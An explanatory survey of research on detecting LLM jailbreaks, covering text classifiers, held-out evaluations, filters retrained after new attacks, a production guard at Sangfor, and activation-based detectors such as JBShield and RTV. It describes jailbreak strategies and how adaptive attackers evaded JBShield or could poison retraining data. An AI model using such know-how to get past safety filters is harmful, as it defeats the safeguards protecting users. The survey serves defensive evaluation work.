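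The chatbot's answer to each message reveals the room. A detector that checks only requests would have to recognise that both messages ask for the same information.

The detector would also have to interpret everything that the model can interpret. If an attacker writes in a code that the model can read and the detector can't, the detector has the same problem PDFRate had when the keywords were written as numbers. Using the model's activations might avoid this mismatch, since they come from the model's own processing of the message. That wouldn't prevent false positives, because a nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a drug is fatal. And if an attacker spreads a request over several harmless-looking messages, the conserved feature might not appear in any single message.

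## Text detectors tested on jailbreak types and dates they had not seen

If all jailbreaks had some features in common, a detector trained on a few types would also catch the others. To test this, researchers leave a type of jailbreak, a data source or a time period out of the training data and test the detector on it. Most detectors tested this way look only at the text and use thousands of word frequencies or a whole neural network. The results therefore show how well they detect new attacks, but not how few features they need.

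### Word frequencies against BERT

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. Nearly all of them came from one public collection of prompts that people had posted online.

The simpler detectors used TF-IDF, which scores each word in a prompt as

(times the word occurs in the prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts that contain the word).

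In the museum's saved messages, "treasure" would score close to zero because almost every message contains it, while "caretaker" would score highly in the few messages that contain it. A classifier then learns which words point to a jailbreak. The main alternative was BERT, a 2018 neural network that takes the surrounding words into account. The researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they adjusted its weights on the labelled prompts.

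On known types of jailbreak, the two best word-frequency models had AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.987 and caught 95.7% and 93.3% of jailbreaks. Fine-tuned BERT had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 98.3%. Its advantage came from the fine-tuning. An ordinary classifier trained on the output of unchanged BERT had an AUROC of 0.912 at best, lower than for both word-frequency models.

These figures are averages over 30 random splits of the data, the easiest kind of test. The researchers had also added reworded copies of prompts, made by translating them into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. If copies of one prompt fell on both sides of a split, the test was easier still. The paper gives no false positive rate, but BERT's accuracy of 98.4% implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of harmless prompts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would mean more than 160 false alarms for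 each attack caught.

### Five types left out of training

Hawkins and colleagues then sorted the jailbreaks by strategy, withheld one type at a time, and trained BERT on the rest. BERT detected 96% of the withheld jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. For three types that claim a special privilege, such as an unrestricted mode, it detected between 96% and 100%. The lowest rate was 92%, for ethical appeals, which give the model a moral reason to break its rules.

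These rates are high, but the three privilege types are similar, and when the researchers withheld one, the other two stayed in training. In the museum, this would be like withholding every message from people claiming to be caretakers while training on messages from people claiming to be designers or guards. Ethical appeals had no similar type in training, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the more likely the detector is to miss it. That is plausible, but it is based on only five types.

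The labels are another weakness. The paper's list of types covers only 272 examples, ten of them ethical appeals. BERT classifiers, with a reported accuracy above 80%, assigned types to the jailbreaks that had no label. Classifiers can reach that accuracy without recognizing a rare type. If ten examples in 272 are ethical appeals, a classifier that never gives that label is right 96% of the time. Some ethical appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data, and some test examples labelled as ethical appeals may have been something else.

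The labels that separate jailbreaks from other prompts are also doubtful. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same public collection poorly suited to training detectors. They kept only about a third of the jailbreaks they took from it, mainly because many of the others were role plays written for a single purpose. They discarded its harmless prompts because these came from forums for prompt writers and didn't resemble ordinary chatbot use.

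### Words that jailbreaks share

Hawkins and colleagues looked for what jailbreaks have in common using KeyBERT, a program that picks out the words closest in meaning to a text as a whole. "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "ethics", "guidelines" and "morality" were among the most common keywords in jailbreaks. "ChatGPT" was also common in the other prompts, but "OpenAI", its developer, was more typical of jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks tend to discuss the model, its developer and the rules they are meant to make it ignore, and that a detector could measure this.

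Such a feature could help against careless attackers, but it is unlikely to be conserved. A role play can work without naming OpenAI, and the girl who asked the museum's chatbot for a rhyme mentioned no rules. The analysis also doesn't show that BERT relied on these words, because KeyBERT examined the prompts, not the detector.

Surface features also cause false positives. For example, a detector may flag a student's harmless question because it mentions OpenAI's guidelines. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests for this problem in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. One of its test sets contains harmless prompts with typical trigger words.

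### Withholding whole sources

Hawkins and colleagues tested only BERT on the withheld types, so their results don't show how well word frequencies would have worked. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, ran a similar comparison with nine public sources of prompts. In one test they mixed the prompts from all nine sources and split them at random. In the other they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The table gives the true positive rates.

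| Detector | Random split | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, support vector machine | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| Word frequencies, random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa, a successor to BERT | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2B, a small language model | 97.1% | 66.5% |

These differences were barely predictable from results on the random split. Word-frequency detectors did worst because they ignore any word that was missing from the training data. They also made wrong predictions with high confidence. One gave 72% of the new attacks such low scores that a system that passes only uncertain cases to a second detector would have let them through.

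Another network, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5% of attacks from the new sources. It had also trained on hate speech, toxic text and disguised jailbreaks, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

This test was harder than withholding one type of jailbreak, because the new sources included AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests. Detectors that had learned to recognise jailbreak templates were therefore tested on many attacks that didn't use a template. Only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts were harmless, too few to measure a low false positive rate.

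Detectors look better than they are when tested on data mixed from several sources, because each source has its own style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 data sets, of which six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. A detector can label prompts from these eleven by recognizing their source, much as the Android malware classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. Withholding each data set from training in turn removes this advantage, and lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912.

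Fomin also ran two public text detectors on this collection. One, from ProtectAI, flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs but only 8% of the injections hidden in other material. The other, from Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs, which makes it unusable as a filter.

### Jailbreaks in order of date

A deployed detector has to work on inputs that arrive after it was trained. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes "temporal bias", an error that occurs when the training data include samples newer than the test samples. Random splits usually have this problem, and splitting the data differently can't fix it if the samples have no dates.

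Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a record of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks had been posted online on known dates.

The researchers had to simulate the dates of the other 3,000. They used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, to reconstruct how the votes for 76 jailbreaks changed. They counted each one as available from the day its votes peaked. Then they drew ten jailbreaks for every day. On average, half of the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, as a novice might, and the other half favoured those gaining votes fastest. They combined each jailbreak with a different harmful request.

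The detector was a language model with three billion parameters, fine-tuned on data from the first month to classify prompts. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month, nine months later.

This decay is mild compared with the losses on new sources, perhaps partly because the simulated data repeats the same texts. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 74 texts (two of the 76 were never drawn), so each text appears about 40 times on average, with different requests. Some repetition is realistic, since people copy popular jailbreaks, but performance might have declined faster with more original attacks.

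### Retraining on its own labels

Retraining on new examples would counter the decline, but people would have to label them. Piet and colleagues used the detector's labels instead. Each week, they added the new prompts with those labels to the training data, then trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 2.0% to 0.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, and from 4.2% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels did no better. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the detection rate without retraining had a margin of error of two percentage points.

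The method works if jailbreaks change gradually. If the museum's detector flags a man who claims to be the new caretaker, it might also flag someone who says the next week that he is "covering for the caretaker". After retraining on that message, it might flag someone who claims to be the caretaker's nephew. But if it misses the girl who asks for a rhyme, her message is added to the training data as harmless, and the detector learns to classify requests for rhymes as harmless.

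Piet and colleagues found that retraining a detector on its own labels can make it worse. When they started with only one week of correctly labelled data, a detector that they never retrained caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Retraining on its own labels lowered this to 97.5% when done weekly and to 96.3% when done every two months. Weekly retraining on correct labels raised it to 99.8%. When they started with a month of labels but retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, it caught 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining.

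### Checking what an input does

The researchers' second method, active monitoring, needs no labelled jailbreaks. It checks whether an input can make a model answer many different harmful requests:

1. A moderation program checks the model's answer. The process continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the same surrounding text and sends the results to a small language model.
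4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the input as a jailbreak.

In the museum example, the system would keep the man's claim to be the new caretaker but replace his question about the treasure with requests for the alarm code or the director's address. If the chatbot answers those too, the claim is a trick that works for different kinds of requests.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, including failed attempts. The self-labelling detector did better on these jailbreaks but worse on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two published methods that generate jailbreaks automatically. Neither method had contributed to the collection. Active monitoring caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks, while the self-labelling detector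 caught 10% and 14%.

This is the best evidence here for relying on a conserved feature. A general-purpose jailbreak can change its wording completely, but it has to make the model answer harmful requests. The feature can miss a jailbreak written for one particular request, because that jailbreak may fail with the other ten. The second step also often failed when part of the input was nonsense.

Active monitoring needs the model's answer and several extra model calls, so Piet and colleagues propose it for finding new attacks rather than blocking them. Analysts could then add the attacks it finds to the training data of a faster detector, which may be able to learn from a single example.

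### Training without any jailbreaks

In the strictest case, which Lin and colleagues call zero-shot detection, the training data contain no jailbreaks. Their detector, Alert, learns from plainly worded requests, so it can recognise a jailbreak if the harmful request inside remains visible. Alert uses the activations of the model that receives the prompt, so it isn't strictly a text detector.

Alert takes these activations from the model's fourth layer. One part of the layer computes two lists of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and multiplies them position by position. Lin and colleagues found that both lists distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but mostly at different positions, so multiplying them weakens the signal. Alert therefore trains a separate classifier on each list and averages their outputs.

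Jailbreaks often surround the request with unusual text. To reduce its influence, Alert gives more weight to tokens that resemble those in the training data. If token i lies at distance d_i from the average harmless prompt, its weight is

e^(−d_i) / (e^(−d_1) + e^(−d_2) + … + e^(−d_n)).

Alert computes a second weight from the distance to the average harmful prompt and uses the mean of the two.

The researchers took harmful requests from three benchmarks (AdvBench, XSTest and StrongREJECT) and turned them into jailbreaks with three published attacks. For each harmful request, a language model wrote a harmless one with similar wording, such as how to make a chair instead of a bomb. About half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

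Alert's average accuracy was 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. The best of five other methods reached 75.8%, 55.6% and 79.5%. Alert's lowest accuracy was 68.4%, for AutoDAN jailbreaks made from XSTest requests on Vicuna. In a separate test on Llama 3, a classifier that used the fourth layer's ordinary output did no better than guessing against AutoDAN. Using the two lists instead raised accuracy to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%.

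Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer after examining the model's activations on AutoDAN jailbreaks, which are also in the test. This overlap probably explains little of the result, since Alert did at least as well on the other two attacks in every comparison.

False positives are a bigger concern. For XSTest on Llama 3, the published scores imply that Alert caught all 40 jailbreaks from each attack but also flagged 3 of the 39 harmless prompts, or 7.7%. Those prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower, but 39 prompts are too few to show whether it is below 1%.

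### Attackers who respond to the detector

All of these tests use attacks that people or programs created without trying to evade the detector. The tests measure how often the detector catches these attacks, including those whose type, source or date was missing from its training data. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The jailbreak writers in their data did adapt as developers improved their models, but they were trying to get past the models' refusals.

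One of the three attacks used to test Alert is called "Adaptive Attack", but it also targets the model, not the detector. Majhi and colleagues disguised prompts with random spelling changes, and their best word-frequency detector still caught 94.2% of them. An attacker who could see the detector's decisions would have kept the changes that evaded it.

An average over withheld attacks says little about someone who can choose which attack to send. Against BERT, such an attacker might start with ethical appeals and leave out any mention of OpenAI. Even blind repetition helps. If a detector misses 4% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

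1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%.

With a miss rate of 0.2%, about 1,000 attempts give the same chance.

Fomin warns that a detector can do well on withheld data sets and still fail against attacks designed to evade it, citing 2025 experiments in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

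## Filters rebuilt after one example of a new jailbreak

A defender who can't stop every new jailbreak can watch for one that works and quickly rebuild the filter to block others like it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works when the defender has seen only one example of each new strategy. They proposed this approach partly because attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release.

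Someone has to notice the first successful jailbreak before the filter can be rebuilt. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender can recognise a harmful answer, but only after the user has received it, perhaps because the check is too slow to run while the model is answering.

### Six strategies, each with a variant

The researchers used six published strategies for writing jailbreaks. One puts the request into code, another approaches a forbidden topic gradually over several messages, and a third has a second language model reword the request until it works. Each strategy had a variant that the defender never saw, such as a different code. These variants make the test harder than one on new examples of a known attack, but easier than one on a held-out family.

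They used 100 harmful requests to produce examples for the defender, another 100 to test the original strategies and a third 100 to test the variants. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, which checked the prompts.

### A thousand look-alikes from one example

A single jailbreak doesn't show which of its features belong to the strategy. In the museum, the girl's message asks for a rhyme and mentions rooms and the treasure. A filter trained on that message alone might learn to look for "treasure" and miss the next visitor, who uses a rhyme to get the alarm code. Polygraph had a similar problem with only two samples of a worm.

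Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write look-alikes. The model summarised the strategy in the observed jailbreak, then applied it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Because the look-alikes use the same strategy for different requests, a filter trained on them should be less likely to rely on the original request.

Training on all the look-alikes cut the success rate of attacks against the best defence, a fine-tuned guard model, from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. When the researchers used fewer look-alikes, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than longer training. Generating the look-alikes with the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, although not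 every step up in model strength helped.

The look-alikes all depend on what one model generates as similar to the original, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate jailbreaks. Some are also faulty. One was meant to ask for a weapon but asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training a filter to treat such prompts as jailbreaks could make it block harmless requests.

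### Regular expressions written by a language model

One of the five defences that Peng and colleagues tested used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For example, the pattern

rhyme.*except

matches any text in which "rhyme" comes somewhere before "except". A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to write a pattern for every observed jailbreak and every look-alike:

1. The model receives one jailbreak and writes a pattern that should match it and similar ones, but not harmless text.
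2. A program checks that the pattern works and runs fast enough, that it matches the jailbreak, and that it matches nothing in a fixed collection of harmless prompts.
3. If the pattern fails, the model receives the reason, including any harmless prompt that it wrongly matched, and tries again. It gets up to five attempts.
4. The filter keeps every pattern that passes and blocks any prompt that matches at least one of them.

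In the museum, the pattern above would match the girl's request for a rhyme about every room except the one with the treasure, but also a harmless request for a rhyme about every planet except Pluto. Given that false positive, the model might narrow the pattern to "rhyme.*room.*except".

The resulting filter has the form of a set cover, but the method doesn't search for a small one. It keeps up to one pattern per jailbreak or look-alike, so the filter can contain thousands, some of which may match little besides the text they were written for. The researchers didn't test whether a few patterns that each match many look-alikes would do better.

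### Fine-tuning a guard on the same examples

For another defence, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 in one pass over the observed jailbreaks and look-alikes (about 5,000 or 6,000, depending on the target) and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then set its threshold so that, on the training data, the system refused the same share of harmless prompts as before.

The other three defences were simpler. One trained a classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. Another showed the guard the five known jailbreaks or look-alikes most similar to each new prompt, without changing the guard's weights. The last tried to steer the target model away from harmful answers by adding a reminder to the prompt.

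### What happened on the variants

With one example of each strategy, the regular expressions and the fine-tuned guard each cut the attack success rate on the original strategies by a factor of more than 15. The guard cut it the most, by 99.6%. On the variants, the guard cut the rate by 93.6%, while the regular expressions and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effectiveness.

The regular expressions probably failed because they depend on wording. If a visitor asks the museum's chatbot for "a poem that names all the rooms but one", the pattern with "rhyme" and "except" doesn't match. The guard had learned much about language and harmful requests before it saw any look-alikes, so it could connect the two messages. Still, 6.4% of the original successes remained on the variants, compared with 0.4% on the strategies the guard had seen.

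All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned guard, and Peng and colleagues considered all the increases acceptable. However, the test prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless prompts for training. The researchers suggest that the guard did well partly because it had fitted that collection. WildChat's creators had also filtered out inappropriate messages, so the collection probably contained few of the harmless prompts that look harmful and cause the most trouble in practice.

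Nobody wrote the variants in response to the rebuilt filters, so the test didn't cover adaptive attackers. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence responds might exploit it. According to *Rapid Poison*, which describes the method as part of Anthropic's safeguards, an attacker can slip crafted examples into the retraining data and make the filter block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks.

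Rebuilding a filter quickly also does not prevent harm from the first successful jailbreak, so it comes too late if a single answer is dangerous enough. It is more useful when attackers need many answers to do damage, or when they test a jailbreak on mild requests before serious ones.

### A guard that retrains in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run since April 2026 at Sangfor, a Chinese company that sells a guard model to other businesses. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters. Two kinds of failure trigger an update.

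One is a new jailbreak technique, meaning a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Sangfor's security team finds these through customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums. The other is a harmful subject that the guard never trained on, such as help with gambling, where nothing about the wording looks like an attack. Customers report most of these, but the system also looks for them by computing a novelty score for each conversation x:

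novelty(x) = average of (1 − similarity between x and x_i),

where x_1 to x_10 are the ten most similar conversations in the training data. It keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data would. New traffic just like the training data would therefore exceed the threshold about 1% of the time, so the system groups these conversations by similarity and passes on only groups of at least 30. People then decide whether a group is a new kind of harm. Ming and colleagues keep this human check partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

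Each update starts from a description of the threat and at least 30 examples, whereas Peng's test used only one. For a new technique, a language model works out rules for rewriting ordinary text in the new form and applies them to harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's collection. The museum could do the same with the girl's trick by adding both harmful and harmless requests for rhymes to the training data, so that the filter can't rely on rhyme alone to identify harmful requests. For a new subject, the harmless examples discuss the same subject without asking for harmful help.

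The system produces about 4,000 examples per update. It checks their format and labels, using rules specific to the threat, and returns faulty ones for repair. For a new technique, it also checks that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories.

It then runs the current guard on every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard is wrong even once or averages 80% confidence or less. The system keeps all the hard examples and adds one easy example for every four hard ones in the class the guard handles worse, either harmful or harmless, and one for every two in the other class. In the gambling update, the published totals imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones, so it added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740.

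The gambling update raised the true positive rate on that subject from 42.6% to 98.9% and lowered the false positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%. Swapping the two proportions gave a false positive rate of 8.0% instead of 1.5%. Training on all 4,000 examples worked almost as well as training on the chosen set, so the main benefit of selecting examples is a smaller training set. This reduction grows with each update, because each one trains a new guard on all the examples kept so far.

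### Large gains, but only on the threat in question

The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms, for six of the threats in the order of the updates.

| New threat | First version | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
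| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Every update solved the problem that triggered it, and later updates undid little of the gain. Updates helped much less against threats they weren't made for. After five updates for other threats, the guard's score on equations had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7.

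One step made an unseen threat harder to detect. In the role-play update, the guard scored too low for release after ordinary training, so the system added a corrective stage focused on its remaining mistakes. That stage raised the role-play score from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the results on all four earlier threats, but the score on equations, which the guard hadn't yet trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

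Scores on six general safety benchmarks mostly held steady or improved. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the score rose from 77.0 to 77.8, fell to 73.8 with the gambling update, and then recovered to 76.8.

Ming and colleagues also reproduced three published attacks that played no part in training. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so there can be no false positives, and F1 is higher than the share of attacks caught. For one attack, which disguises requests in logical notation, the final guard's F1 of 92.4 means that it caught about 86% of the prompts, up from about 56% for the first version. For the other two attacks, the final guard caught about 89% and 94%.

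The six main test sets came mostly from real traffic that the guard had misclassified, with some harmless examples written to be difficult. They can't show the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and they don't show how attackers responded once the updated guard started blocking them.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Look-alikes can widen coverage only to attacks that the models generating them can write, and those models are weak in such languages. As a result, two rounds of training failed and the security team took over.

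The trigger for retraining can also miss a threat. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, because both looked like ordinary text. Sangfor's system handles only single requests and single exchanges, not attacks spread over a longer conversation.

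### Does some prompt always get through?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that guardrails will always need updating because, for any finite set of them, some prompt will bypass it. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

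The proof concerns the length of the computer programs that can print a given prompt. A short program can print a million copies of the letter "a", but printing a million random letters usually takes a long one. Take a large number n and consider, for each forbidden prompt x, the statement

"every program that prints x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding irrelevant text, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Infinitely many of them therefore need a program longer than n bits to print them.

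Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a match, and print that prompt. The program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits when n is one million). If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

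Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocks every prompt is finite and impossible to bypass, though useless. A valid proof would therefore have to use the requirement that harmless prompts get through, and Vassilev's doesn't. The version for prompts of limited length has a further flaw, because in one of its two cases the statement is false and the proof counts the checker's failure to verify it as success.

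The conclusion is still plausible because language is ambiguous, a simpler reason that Vassilev also gives. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter that receives only the question has to treat all three alike, so it will either block some harmless users or let some harmful ones through.

In a June 2026 statement, NIST concluded that developers should keep searching for new jailbreaks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound even if the proof is not. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak require more resources than attackers have.

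Neither the proof nor the ambiguity of language shows how hard such a prompt is to find. Vassilev's argument doesn't quantify the errors a defender must expect, unlike the mistake bounds for worm signatures. Peng's results allow a rough estimate of the attempts an attacker would need. If half of all attempts succeed before an update and attempts are independent, the fine-tuned guard's average reductions mean that an attacker who kept using the original strategy would then need about 500 attempts per success. One who switched to a variant like those in the test would need about 31, which is still easy for anyone who can generate prompts automatically.

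## Jailbreak detection from a few directions inside the model

Word-pattern detectors and guard models classify text, so a jailbreak in unfamiliar wording can get past them until the defender retrains them. A detector that uses the model's activations might avoid this problem, because a jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, whatever its wording. If all jailbreaks do this by changing the activations in a similar way, a few measurements of the activations could reveal them.

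### From activations to a feature

A model's activations include a list of numbers for each token of the prompt at every layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Detectors often use the list for the prompt's last token, because the model computes it from the whole prompt and uses it to produce the first token of its answer.

To turn these lists into one feature, a defender can average them over a set of harmful prompts, average them over a set of harmless prompts, and subtract:

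r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it the refusal direction, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested such directions in 13 open chat models, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*. Adding the direction to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, so the direction helps to cause refusals.

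The defender can then measure how closely a new prompt's activation h lines up with r by computing their cosine similarity:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|).

Here h · r is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and r, and |h| and |r| are their lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 if h and r point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

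Suppose the museum chatbot's activations had only two numbers each. Requests for hints average (1, 2) and blunt demands for the treasure's location average (4, 6), so the direction from the first average to the second is (3, 4). A message with the activation (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96 to this direction, and one with (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. If the museum flags messages above 0.5, it catches the first message and lets the second through.

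### JBShield's two directions

A jailbreak asks for something harmful, unlike a harmless prompt, and gets the model to comply, unlike a blunt harmful request. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) measures these two differences separately, using a "toxic" direction found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones and a "jailbreak" direction found by comparing jailbreaks with blunt harmful requests.

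They don't subtract averages. For the toxic direction, they pair each harmful prompt with a random harmless one and subtract the activations, which gives a list of differences d1 to dN. The direction is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(d1 · v)² + (d2 · v)² + … + (dN · v)².

If all the differences point roughly the same way, v lies close to the line given by subtracting the averages. To see what each direction represents, the researchers looked up the words in the model's vocabulary that lined up best with it. Words such as "toxic" and "danger" matched the toxic direction, while "sure" and "yes" matched the jailbreak direction.

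JBShield checks a new prompt in three steps:

1. At the layer where harmful and harmless examples differ most, it subtracts the harmless average from the prompt's activation and computes the similarity of the result to the toxic direction.
2. At the layer where jailbreaks and blunt harmful requests differ most, it subtracts the harmful average and computes the similarity to the jailbreak direction.
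3. It flags the prompt only if both similarities reach their thresholds.

In the museum example, someone who just asks where the treasure is should trigger only the toxic signal, and the chatbot refuses that request anyway. A real caretaker who mentions his job and asks when the building closes might trigger only the jailbreak signal. The man who says he is the caretaker and has to dust the treasure should trigger both. Requiring both signals avoids some false alarms.

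Calibrating JBShield takes only 30 jailbreaks and similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Its average accuracy was 95% across nine types of jailbreak and five open models. A second component changes the activations of suspicious prompts to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Thirty examples is very few, but Derya and Sunar point out that JBShield needs 30 for every type of attack. It uses a different jailbreak direction, and possibly a different layer, for each type, so the defender has to know which type to expect. The 95% figure therefore applies to new examples of known attacks.

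### Escaping by losing one signal

JBShield's developers had also tested it against attackers who adapted to it, and reported that none succeeded on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar built their own attack because, they say, the developers neither described theirs in detail nor released its code. Derya and Sunar's attacker knew everything about the model and the detector, and could make up to 600 rounds of automatic changes to each prompt.

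Before the attacker adapted, JBShield's accuracy on Llama-3-8B ranged from 77% to 100% across the nine published attacks. An attacker who directly targeted the model's refusals but ignored the detector got at most about 6% of prompts past both.

JBShield stopped working once the attacker also took the detector into account. In the most successful set-up, the attacker produced prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests. JBShield flagged none of the 88, and 47 of them (53.4%) led to a harmful answer. In four other set-ups, the success rate was between 40.6% and 48.4%. The component that changes activations cut the highest rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

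All 88 prompts still triggered the jailbreak signal. JBShield missed them because its rule required both signals, and the toxic signal fell below its threshold. JBShield has no spare features, so it misses a jailbreak if either signal is lost. More calibration data doesn't fix this. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind, the attacker succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, and adding examples didn't steadily lower that rate.

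The jailbreak signal may be more useful alone than paired with JBShield's other signal. When the attacker suppressed only the jailbreak signal, which took just a few rounds, none of the resulting prompts got a harmful answer. This is how a conserved feature would behave. The evidence is thin, though, because the attack stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged a prompt. The tests therefore don't show whether a persistent attacker could suppress both signals and still get an answer. Before relying on the jailbreak signal alone, a defender would also need to know how often harmless prompts trigger it.

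### A fingerprint of fifteen numbers

Derya and Sunar noticed that the prompts that evaded JBShield still had an unusual pattern of similarity to the refusal direction across layers. At layer 18, harmless prompts and blunt harmful requests had similarities of opposite sign, while the attack prompts had similarities close to zero. By layer 32, the attack prompts' similarities had moved towards those of the harmful requests. Derya and Sunar's replacement detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for such unusual patterns across layers.

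RTV computes the cosine similarity to the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers are the prompt's fingerprint. RTV compares it with the fingerprints of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance from each group:

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the new fingerprint, μ is the group's average fingerprint, and Σ is a table of how much each number varies within the group and which numbers rise and fall together. If a fingerprint has only one number, this is its distance from the average in standard deviations. With several numbers, it also depends on whether their combination is unusual for the group.

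For example, if two similarities each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a prompt one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, because the two similarities usually rise and fall together.

RTV keeps the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the distances in the calibration data, so it should flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. Blunt harmful requests count as ordinary here because RTV leaves them for the model to refuse. The method needs no jailbreak examples.

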